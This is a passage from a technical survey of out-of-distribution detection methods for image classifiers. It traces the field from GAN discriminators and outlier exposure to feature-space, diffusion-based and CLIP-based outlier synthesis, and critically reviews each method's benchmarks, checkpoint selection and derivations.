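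The new version requires training outliers and OOD test images to come from different categories. It also sets aside OOD images for tuning, from categories that do not appear in the test. This rules out the kind of tuning Lee and colleagues used. The benchmark supplies training outliers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, but not for the full 1,000 classes.

Zhang and colleagues tested nearly 40 methods and their combinations on ImageNet and found that no single method was best on every dataset. They reported separate results for near-OOD inputs, which resemble the familiar classes, and far-OOD inputs, such as digits or textures for a classifier of objects. This separation matters for outlier exposure because its average result in the 2018 experiments came largely from inputs that were easy to distinguish.

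By 2025, outlier exposure was still strong but no longer clearly ahead. *RankOOD* (2025) compares many detectors with a new one that trains without outliers and relies on how a classifier ranks the classes. On far-OOD inputs, the new detector outperformed every method based on outlier exposure on all reported metrics, for classifiers of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

*RankOOD* claims the best FPR95 on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100 only among methods that do not use outliers, which suggests that at least one method with outliers did better. One would expect the opposite from the 2018 results, where outlier exposure helped most on distant inputs. However, the rankings come from the developers of a competing detector, and the results of methods that use real outliers depend on which outliers the benchmark supplies.

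## Detectors built from unstable adversarial training, 2018 to 2023

Outlier exposure needs a suitable set of real outliers, which may not be available in fields such as video surveillance. From 2018, several groups trained networks adversarially on familiar data alone and used the discriminator as the detector. But a discriminator keeps changing during training, and at the ideal end point it outputs 1/2 on all real data, so how well it works as a detector depends on when training stops.

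### A one-class classifier with no clear stopping point

Sabokrou, Khalooei and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Learned One-Class Classifier for Novelty Detection*, replaced the generator with a reconstructor R. This is an autoencoder that receives a training image x with added Gaussian noise η and tries to output the clean image. The discriminator D learns to distinguish original images from reconstructions:

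$$\min_R \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x,\eta}[\log(1 - D(R(x+\eta)))] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\eta}\|x - R(x+\eta)\|^2$$

The last term, with λ = 0.4, keeps each reconstruction close to its original. At test time, the detector passes the input through R and thresholds D(R(x)). Because R has learned to reconstruct only the familiar class, it should clean up familiar images and distort unfamiliar ones, which makes the two groups easier to separate.

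This score is useful only between two extremes. If R reproduces the data perfectly, D's best output on the data is 1/2, and the loss does not determine its output anywhere else. If D learns to recognise every reconstruction, its output is near 0 on reconstructions of familiar images too, because those were its negative examples in training. A threshold would then work only if unfamiliar images happened to score even lower.

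Sabokrou and colleagues found it difficult to derive a stopping rule from the two losses, so they used what they called a subjective criterion, stopping once the reconstruction error fell below a small threshold. They warned that the stopping point is "very critical", because too little training leaves the networks immature and too much confuses R. Their rule depends only on R's error and does not check whether D still separates familiar from unfamiliar images.

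They tested the method on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 object categories. The familiar images came from one, three or five categories, with an equal number of outliers from a mixed "clutter" category:

| Familiar categories | R-graph (best earlier method) | D(x) | D(R(x)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 93.2% | 94.2% |
| 3 | 92.9% | 93.0% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 91.3% | 91.3% | 92.3% |

Passing the input through R raised AUROC by about one percentage point, and the largest lead over R-graph was also one point. Changing the size and order of the convolutional layers added another 2 to 4 points, so the ranking may depend on how carefully each method was tuned.

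### Old is Gold: reusing an early generator

In *Old is Gold*, Zaheer, Lee and colleagues (2020) measured how much it matters when training stops. They trained a similar pair of networks on UCSD Ped2, a set of surveillance videos in which pedestrians are normal and bicycles, skateboards and vehicles are anomalies. The AUROC sometimes reached high peaks but fluctuated substantially, even between consecutive epochs.

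Their remedy has two phases. In the first, they run ordinary adversarial training and save an early copy of the reconstructor, R<sub>old</sub>, usually after the first epoch, when its reconstructions are still poor. In the second, they freeze both reconstructors and train only the discriminator, for 75 steps, to distinguish good reconstructions from bad ones.

The good examples are real images and the trained reconstructor's output. The bad examples are R<sub>old</sub>'s output and "pseudo-anomalies". To make a pseudo-anomaly, they pass two training images through R<sub>old</sub>, average the results pixel by pixel, and pass the average through the trained R:

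$$\bar x = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(R_{old}(x_i) + R_{old}(x_j)\big), \qquad \text{pseudo-anomaly} = R(\bar x)$$

The discriminator now outputs high values for bad reconstructions:

$$\max_D \; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(x))] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(R(x)))] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}[\log D(R_{old}(x))] + (1-\beta)\, \mathbb{E}[\log D(R(\bar x))]$$

In this second phase, the discriminator optimises a single objective on the output of fixed networks, so it no longer has an opponent that could make it cycle. The open-set methods of 2017 and 2018 avoided instability in the same way. This method also makes use of a by-product of training, the early reconstructor.

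Zaheer and colleagues started the second phase from several different epochs of the first. AUROC varied much less afterwards, and further steps did not lower it. Using a copy from any of the first ten epochs as R<sub>old</sub> gave comparable results, as did using a network whose parameters were the average of all earlier copies.

They also removed parts of the second phase to see which ones it needed:

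| Training on Ped2 | AUROC |
|---|---|
| First phase only | 92.9% |
| Second phase, without real images or pseudo-anomalies | 94.4% |
| Second phase, without pseudo-anomalies | 95.1% |
| Second phase, without R<sub>old</sub>'s reconstructions | 95.9% |
| Second phase, with raw averages in place of pseudo-anomalies | 88.5% |
| Complete second phase | 98.1% |

The raw averages lowered AUROC below its first-phase level. At test time, D receives only images that have passed through R, so it needs to learn what R does to unusual inputs, which it cannot learn from averages that have not passed through R.

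Adding R<sub>old</sub>'s reconstructions to the pseudo-anomalies raised AUROC by 2.2 points, which is harder to explain because the default β of 0.001 gives them only a thousandth of the total weight on the bad examples. Some of the gain may be variation between runs.

On Caltech-256, the method reached 98.2%, 97.7% and 98.1% with one, three and five familiar categories, well above Sabokrou and colleagues' results. But the length of the first phase still depended on test anomalies. Zaheer and colleagues ran it for 20 to 30 epochs because the unmodified detector's performance peaked in that range, and they could only find those peaks by testing on anomalies. This is less serious than it would be for the original method because the second phase is stable.

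### OpenGAN

Kong and Ramanan took a more direct approach, which was to save the discriminator throughout training and keep the best one. Their method, which Kong and Ramanan (2021) describe in *OpenGAN*, combines a GAN with outlier exposure. The discriminator learns to separate familiar data from both real outliers and generated samples:

$$\max_D \min_G \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{in}}[\log D(x)] + \lambda_o\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{out}}[\log(1 - D(x))] + \lambda_G\, \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

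This reduces to an ordinary two-class network trained on real outliers when λ<sub>G</sub> = 0, and to an ordinary GAN when λ<sub>o</sub> = 0. Kong and Ramanan call the GAN version OpenGAN-0 when they use real outliers to choose among the saved discriminators.

The same calculation as for an ordinary GAN gives the best discriminator for a fixed generator:

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{in}(x)}{p_{in}(x) + \lambda_o\, p_{out}(x) + \lambda_G\, p_G(x)}$$

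If the real outliers do not overlap with the data, the ideal generator still copies the data. D* is then 1/(1 + λ<sub>G</sub>) on familiar inputs and 0 on the real outliers. In one set of experiments, Kong and Ramanan most often selected λ<sub>G</sub> = 0.05, which would make D* 0.95 on familiar inputs. Even a perfect generator would therefore do little harm to a discriminator that also trains on real outliers.

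OpenGAN-0 has no such protection, because its discriminator does not train on real outliers.

### Why the last checkpoint and the lowest error both fail

The supplement to the OpenGAN paper plots OpenGAN-0's AUROC by training epoch on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. On each dataset, the best detector is an intermediate checkpoint, a copy of the network's parameters saved partway through training. Longer training does not reliably improve detection, and the last checkpoint can be much worse than the best one.

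Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest training error also failed. That error measures how well D separates real images from generated ones, but the detector has to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Kong and Ramanan compared D's performance on the two tasks at checkpoints from epoch 0 to epoch 50 and found no correlation. Recognising generated images was also much easier than recognising unfamiliar ones.

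They gave two explanations for why late checkpoints failed. One was that training is unstable, and the other was that adversarial training eventually leaves the discriminator unable to distinguish familiar data from generated samples, although they acknowledged that such an equilibrium hardly exists in practice. Their own examples also count against the second explanation, at least for the discriminators they kept, which easily recognised the generated images and gave them low probabilities of being familiar.

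These examples fit better with Arjovsky and Bottou's finding that a discriminator can separate generated images from real ones almost perfectly. In doing so, the discriminator may learn only the flaws of one generator, which are of little use for recognising a real photograph of an unfamiliar object.

Kong and Ramanan made two large changes. They kept the checkpoint that best separated familiar images from a validation set of real outliers, and they trained the GAN on features instead of pixels.

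### Features in place of pixels

The features come from the layer just before the logits of an already trained K-class classifier. For image classification, the classifier is a ResNet18, an 18-layer network that represents each image as 512 numbers. The generator turns 64 noise values into 512 feature values, and the discriminator trains on both real and generated features. The classifier stays fixed, so its accuracy on the known classes cannot fall. The generator and discriminator are only about 2 MB each.

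Kong and Ramanan first tested OpenGAN-0 on the same open-set task as Neal and colleagues. The table gives average AUROC over five random splits of the classes:

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 97.7% | 88.6% | 75.7% | 57.7% |
| OpenMax | 98.1% | 89.4% | 81.1% | 57.6% |
| G-OpenMax | 98.4% | 89.6% | 67.5% | 58.0% |
| Counterfactual images | 98.8% | 91.0% | 69.9% | 58.6% |
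| Nearest neighbour, pixels | 93.1% | 53.4% | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Nearest neighbour, features | 98.1% | 88.8% | 80.1% | 69.2% |
| OpenGAN-0, pixels | 98.7% | 88.1% | 97.1% | 79.5% |
| OpenGAN-0, features | 99.9% | 98.8% | 97.3% | 90.7% |

Plain softmax confidence scores higher on CIFAR-10 than the two earlier methods with generated outliers, probably because it was run with a better classifier. Kong and Ramanan ran softmax confidence themselves but copied the other two results from earlier papers. In Neal and colleagues' own comparison, softmax confidence had reached only 67.7%. The gap between 75.7% for softmax confidence and 69.9% for Neal and colleagues' method is therefore not evidence that generated outliers made detection worse.

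The features account for part of OpenGAN-0's success. A nearest-neighbour detector, which measures the distance to the closest training example, improved from 53.4% to 88.8% on SVHN when it used features instead of pixels. But on CIFAR-10, OpenGAN-0 was almost as good on pixels as on features, and far better than the nearest-neighbour detector with either input.

Similar changes also helped the BiGAN, a different type of GAN that trains an encoder alongside the generator. Either its reconstruction error or its discriminator can serve as the detector. On CIFAR-10 pixels, the reconstruction error had an AUROC of 92.4% and the discriminator 96.8%. With features, they reached 96.7% and 97.3%. Kong and Ramanan selected all of these models using a validation set, so the results do not show how well the discriminator would perform without selection.

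These numbers probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. The paper reports AUROC on the validation set, which also appears to be the set used to choose checkpoints. The outliers used for that choice come from the same unfamiliar classes as the test outliers. Choosing checkpoints this way favours a method whose results fluctuate, as with the best results that Lee and colleagues reported.

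### Does selection on real outliers give up the original aim?

Generated outliers were appealing because they required no real ones. OpenGAN-0 trains without real outliers but needs some to choose a checkpoint. This is a weaker requirement than outlier exposure, because choosing one of 50 checkpoints conveys less than six bits of information about the outliers. A network trained on thousands of outlier images can learn far more about them, including details that do not carry over to other inputs.

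A second experiment supports this. Kong and Ramanan used Tiny ImageNet as the familiar data and four other datasets as outliers: CIFAR-10, SVHN, MNIST and Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. They used one of the four for training or selection and tested on each in turn. The averages below leave out the cases where both datasets were the same, which leaves 12 pairs:

| Detector | Real outliers used for | Average AUROC | Lowest AUROC |
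|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class network, pixels | training | 51.2% | 10.0% |
| OpenGAN-0, pixels | selection only | 94.4% | 55.0% |
| OpenGAN, pixels | training | 95.9% | 83.5% |
| Two-class network, features | training | 89.3% | 69.9% |
| OpenGAN-0, features | selection only | 98.0% | 93.4% |
| OpenGAN, features | training | 98.0% | 96.7% |

With pixels as input, the two-class network overfitted to its training outliers and did no better than guessing on outliers from a new dataset. OpenGAN-0 did much better using the same outliers only to select a checkpoint. Its lowest result, 55.0%, came from selecting on CIFAR-10 and testing on MNIST, so a checkpoint that scores very well on one kind of outlier can be nearly useless on another.

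OpenGAN and the two-class network used their last checkpoints in this experiment, so the last checkpoint is not always a bad choice, at least when the discriminator also trains on real outliers. This agrees with the formula for D*, where real outliers keep D low on part of the space whatever the generator does.

The four datasets look very different from one another and, for the most part, from Tiny ImageNet, so they do not test whether selection also works on closely related classes. Simple density estimates also do well on them. A Gaussian mixture model fitted to the classifier's features averaged 94.5% over all pairs, compared with 98.4% for OpenGAN.

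Selection alone worked less well in the third experiment. A network assigns each pixel of a Cityscapes image to one of 19 classes, and the detector has to find pixels that belong to none of them, such as those of a stroller. Kong and Ramanan held out ten images for selection and tested on 500 others. OpenGAN-0 reached 70.9% on features, slightly below the 72.1% of softmax confidence, and only 54.9% on pixels.

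Training on real outlier pixels made a much larger difference. A two-class network trained on features reached an AUROC of 86.1%, and OpenGAN reached 88.5%. With outlier pixels from only ten training images, OpenGAN reached 76.1%, and with 50 images it reached 84.9%. OpenGAN-0 outperformed the two-class network when that network had outliers from only ten images, but the two-class network did better when it had outliers from 50.

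Anyone with enough real outliers to choose a checkpoint should therefore consider training on them as well. Using them only for selection makes most sense when there are very few, or when they differ so much from the expected inputs that training on them would cause overfitting. This gives up the strict aim of using no outliers, as Lee and colleagues also did when they tuned their method on OOD images. OpenGAN at least states this dependence explicitly, and its second experiment tests selection with outliers from a different source.

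Artificial outliers might make it possible to keep the original aim. Kong and Ramanan showed that a GAN's own samples are a poor guide for selecting a discriminator, but this does not rule out images made in other ways. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, tuned outlier exposure on altered training images. The OpenGAN experiments do not show whether such images would also identify a good discriminator.

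Kong and Ramanan warned that an unrepresentative validation set could seriously harm detection. They also found that D's outputs are poorly calibrated, so 0.5 is not a suitable threshold. AUROC does not reflect this problem, but anyone deploying the detector has to set a threshold, which again requires examples of both groups.

### Training the GAN first and the boundary generator afterwards

A different way to avoid instability is to let the GAN finish before any network looks for the boundary. Dionelis, Yaghoobi and Tsaftaris (2021) did this in *Tail of Distribution GAN (TailGAN)*. They first train a GAN that can also estimate the probability density of an image, which an ordinary GAN cannot do. They then freeze it and train a second generator with a loss made of four terms:

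- The first penalises high density under the frozen model, which moves samples out of the data.
- The second penalises distance from the nearest familiar image, which keeps them close.
- The third rewards high entropy, so that the samples vary.
- The fourth penalises the generator when different noise vectors produce nearly the same image.

The second generator starts as a copy of the first, so its samples begin inside the data and move outwards. Since the density model no longer changes, this stage is ordinary minimisation. Dionelis and colleagues reported that all four terms decreased during training on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

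TailGAN can use only GANs that provide a density. *OMASGAN*, by Dionelis, Yaghoobi and Tsaftaris (2021), removes this restriction. In its first stage, an ordinary generator G learns the data. In the second, G stays fixed and a boundary generator B minimises

$$-m(B, G) + \mu\, \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\min_j \|B(z) - G(z_j)\|\Big] + \nu\, \mathbb{E}_{z_i}\Bigg[\frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{\|z_i - z_j\|}{\|B(z_i) - B(z_j)\|}\Bigg]$$

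Here m is a measure of the difference between the two distributions, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which a discriminator estimates from samples, and N is the batch size. The first term moves B's samples away from G's, and the second keeps each one near the closest of G's samples.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at its maximum once the two distributions no longer overlap. Moving B's samples further from the data then increases the distance term without increasing the divergence, so the saturation that hampers an ordinary generator here favours samples just outside the data.

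The third term counteracts mode collapse. For two noise vectors 10 apart, the ratio of noise distance to image distance is 1 if their images are also 10 apart, and 100 if the images are only 0.1 apart.

In the third stage, another generator G′ learns the data again while avoiding B's samples. A final discriminator J learns to separate B's samples from both real images and samples from G′, and its output is the anomaly score. A later version of the paper adds a second term to the score, based on the divergence between G′ and the test image.

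Dionelis and colleagues contrasted their boundary samples with the outliers in Zaheer and colleagues' Old is Gold. They considered its blurred early reconstructions too far from the boundary and too narrow a definition of an anomaly. Old is Gold used a simpler method, however, and each extra stage in Dionelis and colleagues' method can inherit errors from the one before. If G misses part of the data, B can place its samples on real images that G never learned to produce.

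### What OMASGAN's convergence argument establishes

Dionelis and colleagues argue that the boundary generator's loss has a global minimum because the loss is continuous and the generator's parameters stay within a closed and bounded set. Even if this minimum exists, gradient descent may not find it. The loss is also not continuous everywhere, since its third term divides by zero when two noise vectors produce the same image.

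Dionelis and colleagues also claim that wherever training stops, B's samples lie on the boundary. This does not follow from the existence of a minimum either, because where the samples settle depends on μ and ν, which they set separately for each dataset. With a very large μ, for example, the distance term could hold the samples inside the data.

The first and third stages are still GANs. The paper states that alternating gradient descent is guaranteed to converge to a local optimum in these stages, but on the Dirac-GAN the same method can circle forever without converging. Training in stages prevents the boundary generator from disturbing the networks trained before it, but it does not make either GAN stable.

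The paper also gives a general formula for the best generator in the third stage:

$$p_{G'} = (1 + \gamma)\, p_{in} - \gamma\, p_B$$

where γ is the weight on the boundary samples. Outside the data $p_{in}$ is zero, so any boundary sample there would give $p_{G'}$ a negative density, which is impossible. The formula can hold only if B's samples lie within the data, and even there they must not be too dense.

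### How much the stages helped

OMASGAN's main test leaves out one class at a time. The familiar data consist of nine classes without labels, and the tenth class is anomalous. Average AUROC improved from stage to stage:

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| First GAN only | 59% | 57% |
| After retraining with boundary samples | 71% | 64% |
| Final discriminator J | 84% | 71% |

The last step changes both the training and the anomaly score, since the first two rows use a divergence score and the third uses J's output. The table therefore does not show how much of the final improvement comes from training on the boundary samples.

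On MNIST, Dionelis and colleagues report a lead of at least 24 percentage points over the other methods, including TailGAN, and on CIFAR-10 a lead of at least 7. The CIFAR-10 lead is less certain than it looks, since results there differed by about 5 points between random seeds, and they fixed the seed at 2 because it gave more consistent results than the two alternatives.

OMASGAN, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, had an AUROC of 76%. In Hein and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had reached 85% on the same pair of datasets without training on outliers, although it had the advantage of class labels.

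### From OpenGAN to supervised exploration

Later work continued to generate features instead of images. In *Out-of-distribution Detection with Boundary Aware Learning*, Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used a generator that starts with features that are easy to tell from familiar ones and produces progressively harder ones, while a discriminator learns to separate the two groups. They reported better detection than earlier methods on standard image benchmarks.

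*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) examines a different kind of instability, in which small, deliberately chosen pixel changes to test images make detectors fail. Almost all existing defences performed worse than guessing on the altered images. The paper's own detector, the adversarially trained discriminator (ATD), builds on OpenGAN. It takes its features from a classifier already trained to resist such changes, and its discriminator also trains on altered inputs. ATD detected altered images much better than the earlier methods and remained accurate on unaltered ones.

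*SEE-OoD*, by Song, Sun and colleagues (2023), uses a small set of real outliers during training. The discriminator scores inputs with a measure based on the Wasserstein distance and learns from both real and generated outliers. Its feedback guides the generator towards regions that the real outliers do not cover. A network trained only on the few real outliers tends to overfit, and Song and colleagues reported that adding the generated ones improved detection of unseen kinds of outlier.

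## Outlier synthesis with feature models, diffusion models and language models, 2022 to 2026

OpenGAN and its successors moved outlier generation from pixels to features but still trained a generator against a discriminator. From 2022, researchers replaced the generator, first with a formula for sampling features and then with pretrained image models. In *VOS*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) avoided GANs, arguing that generating images in a high-dimensional pixel space is hard to optimise and that a classifier already provides a smaller feature space, where one can make outliers without training a generative model.

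### Virtual outliers from class Gaussians

VOS stands for virtual outlier synthesis. The outliers are "virtual" because they are feature vectors with no corresponding images. Du and colleagues designed VOS mainly for networks that locate and classify objects in a photograph, but it also works for classifying whole images.

The method assumes that the features h(x) of each class, taken from the layer before the logits, follow a Gaussian distribution. Each training step has four parts:

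1. Add the newest features of each class to a queue and drop the oldest. For Pascal VOC, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of object, the queue holds 1,000 features per class.
2. Compute the mean of each class and one covariance matrix for all classes:

$$\hat\mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k} \sum_{i:\, y_i = k} h(x_i), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k} \sum_{i:\, y_i = k} \big(h(x_i) - \hat\mu_k\big)\big(h(x_i) - \hat\mu_k\big)^\top$$

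3. Draw 10,000 vectors from each class's Gaussian and keep only the least likely one as an outlier.
4. Pass the outliers through the last layer to get their logits, then update the network on its usual loss plus β times an uncertainty loss.

The uncertainty loss depends on the energy of an input, which is low when at least one logit is high:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

A small network φ turns the energy into a probability that the input is in-distribution, and the loss trains this probability towards 1 on real features and 0 on outliers v:

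$$P_{ID}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\phi(E(x))}}, \qquad L = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{in}}[\log P_{ID}(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{v}[\log(1 - P_{ID}(v))]$$

If φ leaves the energy unchanged, $P_{ID}$ is the discriminator that Salimans and colleagues built from a classifier's logits in 2016. VOS therefore trains a discriminator as a GAN does, but replaces the generator with a sampling rule. The rule has no parameters of its own to train, so it avoids the vanishing gradients and cycling around an equilibrium that can occur when training a generator.

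The outliers lie closer to the data than "least likely of 10,000" suggests. The Mahalanobis distance counts standard deviations from the mean and combines them over all directions. The features have 1,024 dimensions, so if the Gaussian model were exact, nearly every real feature would be at a distance of about 32 from its class mean, and the least likely of 10,000 draws would be at about 35. A typical virtual outlier is thus less than 10% further out than an ordinary feature, and the difference comes from many small deviations rather than one large one.

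### Comparisons with GAN images and other outliers

Du and colleagues compared several kinds of outlier on the Pascal VOC network, with objects from another photograph collection, MS-COCO, as the OOD inputs:

| Training outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None, with energy as the score | 83.7% |
| GAN images | 83.7% |
| Known objects blended in pixel space, two settings | 61.2% and 64.0% |
| Features of known objects with added noise | 68.0% |
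| Pure Gaussian noise in feature space | 86.0% |
| Virtual outliers | 88.7% |
| Real photographs (outlier exposure) | 90.2% |

Training with GAN images as outliers worked no better than training without outliers. Pure noise gave almost half the gain that virtual outliers did, so a good part of the benefit came from working in feature space with the new loss rather than from placing the outliers carefully. Blended objects and slightly altered features made detection much worse than using no outliers, because an outlier that still looks like a known object trains the network to reject objects it should accept.

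A difference in loss may explain part of the gap in the GAN comparison. Du and colleagues wrote that all the variants used the same loss, but their appendix describes the GAN version with Lee and colleagues' KL penalty instead, at a weight of 0.1. In the ten-class calculation for the ideal joint objective, a generator at this weight does far better by copying the data than by generating samples away from it.

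On CIFAR-10, the result depended heavily on the network. These AUROC values are averages over six sets of OOD images:

| Training and score | WideResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, softmax confidence | 90.9% | 92.5% |
| Ordinary, energy | 91.9% | 94.5% |
| Joint training with a GAN | 89.6% | 54.1% |
| VOS | 94.1% | 95.3% |

With DenseNet, joint training turned a good detector into one barely better than guessing. A failed GAN run would produce a result like this, and Du and colleagues do call GAN synthesis unstable. But they reported no spread over repeated GAN runs, so we can't tell from the table whether instability or poor settings caused the drop. In the same table, VOS improved on the plain energy score by only 0.8 points with DenseNet.

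VOS hardly affected performance on the known classes. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.84% to 94.68%, and the precision of object recognition on Pascal VOC rose from 48.7% to 48.9%. Putting the virtual outliers into a reject class gave an AUROC of 85.3% on Pascal VOC, compared with 88.7% for the energy loss. This agrees with most earlier comparisons of the two approaches.

### From features back to images

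Two methods from 2023 extended VOS. Non-parametric outlier synthesis (NPOS) also makes outliers in feature space, but it doesn't assume, as VOS does, that each class is Gaussian. Dream-OOD uses a diffusion model to turn sampled features into images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and generates a new image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. It trains on a single denoising loss, without a discriminator, so it avoids the adversarial training that GANs need.

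Dream-OOD uses two pretrained models. Stable Diffusion generates an image from a text prompt such as "A picture of a wolf", and CLIP's text encoder supplies the numerical representation, or embedding, of each word. Dream-OOD first trains an image encoder so that the features of wolf photographs lie close to the embedding of "wolf". It then samples an unlikely feature from this space, inserts it into the prompt in place of the class name, and uses Stable Diffusion to generate an image from the result.

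Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025) objected in *BOOD* that an unlikely feature is not necessarily near a boundary between classes. Their method starts from the same text-aligned space but searches for that boundary directly.

### BOOD: crossing the class boundary

BOOD classifies a feature by comparing it with the embeddings of the class names. To find how close a training feature z with label y is to another class, it moves the feature step by step in the direction that increases the classification loss ℓ:

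$$z_{\text{new}} = z + 0.015 \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_z\, \ell(f(z), y)\big)$$

BOOD measures a feature's distance to the class boundary as the number of steps until the predicted class changes, up to a maximum of 100. It keeps the 5% of features with the shortest distances and moves each one across the boundary and two steps beyond it. Stable Diffusion then decodes the results into 1,000 images per class. A new ResNet-34 classifier trains on the real data and these 100,000 images, with cross-entropy and an energy loss like that of VOS.

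The method targets the class boundary, which differs from the edge of the data. If a wolf feature crosses into the region for "fox" and the two classes lie apart, it ends up in the gap between them, where Dai and colleagues wanted their complement generator to put samples. If the classes touch, the feature may describe a fox. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this risk and show that with more steps the images gradually turn into another known class.

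Their tests used five sets of OOD images for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. In these results, FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted when the detector accepts 95% of the ID images:

| Training | CIFAR-100: FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy | ImageNet-100: FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, softmax confidence | 80.2% | 76.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% | 90.0% | 87.6% |
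| Joint training with a GAN | 87.4% | 69.2% | 70.1% | 85.4% | 67.0% | 79.5% |
| VOS | 74.0% | 79.5% | 78.6% | 49.0% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| NPOS | 46.7% | 85.9% | 78.2% | 44.0% | 89.0% | 85.4% |
| Dream-OOD | 40.3% | 90.2% | 78.9% | 38.8% | 92.0% | 87.5% |
| BOOD | 10.7% | 97.4% | 78.0% | 35.4% | 92.4% | 87.9% |

On CIFAR-100, BOOD had an average FPR95 of 10.67%, compared with 40.31% for Dream-OOD. The improvement was largest on house numbers (from 58.8% to 5.4%) and textures (from 46.6% to 5.1%), but BOOD still misclassified 40.6% of the scene photographs from Places365 as in-distribution. On ImageNet-100, the average fell by only 3.4 points, and NPOS remained far better on textures, with an FPR95 of 9.0% compared with BOOD's 51.9%.

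This 2025 comparison still uses Lee and colleagues' method as its GAN entry. The method reduced accuracy by about 9 points on CIFAR-100 and 8 on ImageNet-100, whereas Lee and colleagues had found no loss on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. These results are stronger evidence that joint training harms classification, but they come from the developers of a competing method.

The comparison also favours the methods that use pretrained models, because Stable Diffusion and CLIP were trained on enormous collections of captioned images, which include many things absent from CIFAR-100. A GAN or VOS uses only the classifier's training images. Dream-OOD and BOOD need no hand-picked outlier dataset, but they still draw on outside data, much as outlier exposure does.

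### When the outliers contain familiar objects

Liao and colleagues also tested the two parts of BOOD separately on CIFAR-100:

| Features that the diffusion model decodes | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Features near the class boundary, not moved | 99.6% | 7.8% |
| Random features, moved across the boundary | 44.3% | 89.8% |
| Features near the class boundary, moved across it | 10.7% | 97.4% |

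In the first row, the "outliers" are images of the known classes. Training on them reversed the detector, so that it ranked an image from a known class as more anomalous than an unfamiliar one in 92% of pairs. The classifier had probably learned to associate the known objects with the outlier label. This case is extreme because every outlier came from an unaltered feature of a known class, but it shows how much damage mislabelled outliers can do.

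In the second row, BOOD started from randomly chosen features, and its FPR95 was slightly worse than Dream-OOD's 40.3%. Its advantage therefore depended on starting with training images that were already close to another class. Randomly chosen features take more steps to reach the boundary, and each step's direction depends on the classifier's gradient, so errors may accumulate.

Liao and colleagues also note that the classifier can misplace the boundary, the diffusion model may produce poor images for data unlike its training set, and the settings may be hard to tune. Both their method and Dream-OOD take almost 17 hours on CIFAR-100, including 7.5 hours to generate the images.

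### SynOOD: editing one photograph at a time

*Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SynOOD, a method that replaces the main subject of a real photograph. SynOOD first asks LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, to list everything in the photograph except the main object. For a photograph of a panda, the list might be "bamboo", "tourist", "leaf" and "railing". A version of Stable Diffusion that edits existing images then redraws the photograph with this list as its prompt.

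SynOOD limits the strength of the edit, so the new image keeps the style and setting of the original. ResNet-50, an ordinary ImageNet classifier, computes the energy of the new image, and SynOOD uses the gradient of that energy to adjust the diffusion model's starting noise ε. It repeats this three times per photograph. The exact gradient would have to pass through all 20 denoising steps, which takes a lot of computation, so SynOOD approximates that part of the calculation by a constant.

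This resembles Neal and colleagues' 2018 counterfactual images, which also came from real photographs and a gradient on the classifier's logits. The main differences are the pretrained diffusion model, which can generate realistic photographs, and the text prompt, which specifies what should replace the subject.

The published guidance loss is puzzling. With the temperature set to 1, it is

$$L(\epsilon) = m_{out} - \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x_{syn})}$$

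where $m_{out}$ is a constant and $x_{syn}$ the edited image. The update lowers this loss, which raises the logits and makes the image look more familiar to ResNet-50. Li and colleagues describe the opposite effect, in which the panda gradually disappears. Either the formula has a sign error or the prompt removes the panda while the gradient keeps the image from straying too far. The two readings place the samples on different sides of the intended boundary, which is a threshold on ResNet-50's energy.

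SynOOD does not train a new K-class classifier on the edited images. Its detector is based on CLIP and compares an image with the names of the known classes, $\mathcal{Y}$, and with a list of "negative labels", $\mathcal{Y}^-$, which are words for other things:

$$S(x) = \frac{\text{sim}(x, \mathcal{Y})}{\text{sim}(x, \mathcal{Y}) + \text{sim}(x, \mathcal{Y}^-)}$$

Here sim is the sum of CLIP's similarities between the image and the labels. An unfamiliar animal that looks like a panda can score highly because the nearest label may still be "panda". SynOOD therefore assigns each edited image a negative label and trains one extra layer on top of CLIP's frozen image encoder to match the images to those labels. It separately adjusts the text features of about half the negative labels.

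Li and colleagues report that their method raises AUROC by 2.80% and lowers FPR95 by 11.13% compared with earlier methods on benchmarks that use all 1,000 ImageNet classes as ID data. The extra layer adds less than 1% more parameters. The method depends on pretrained LLaVA, Stable Diffusion, ResNet-50 and CLIP models, so it suits everyday photographs better than specialised images, such as medical scans, that these models may represent poorly.

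### Outliers between two percentiles

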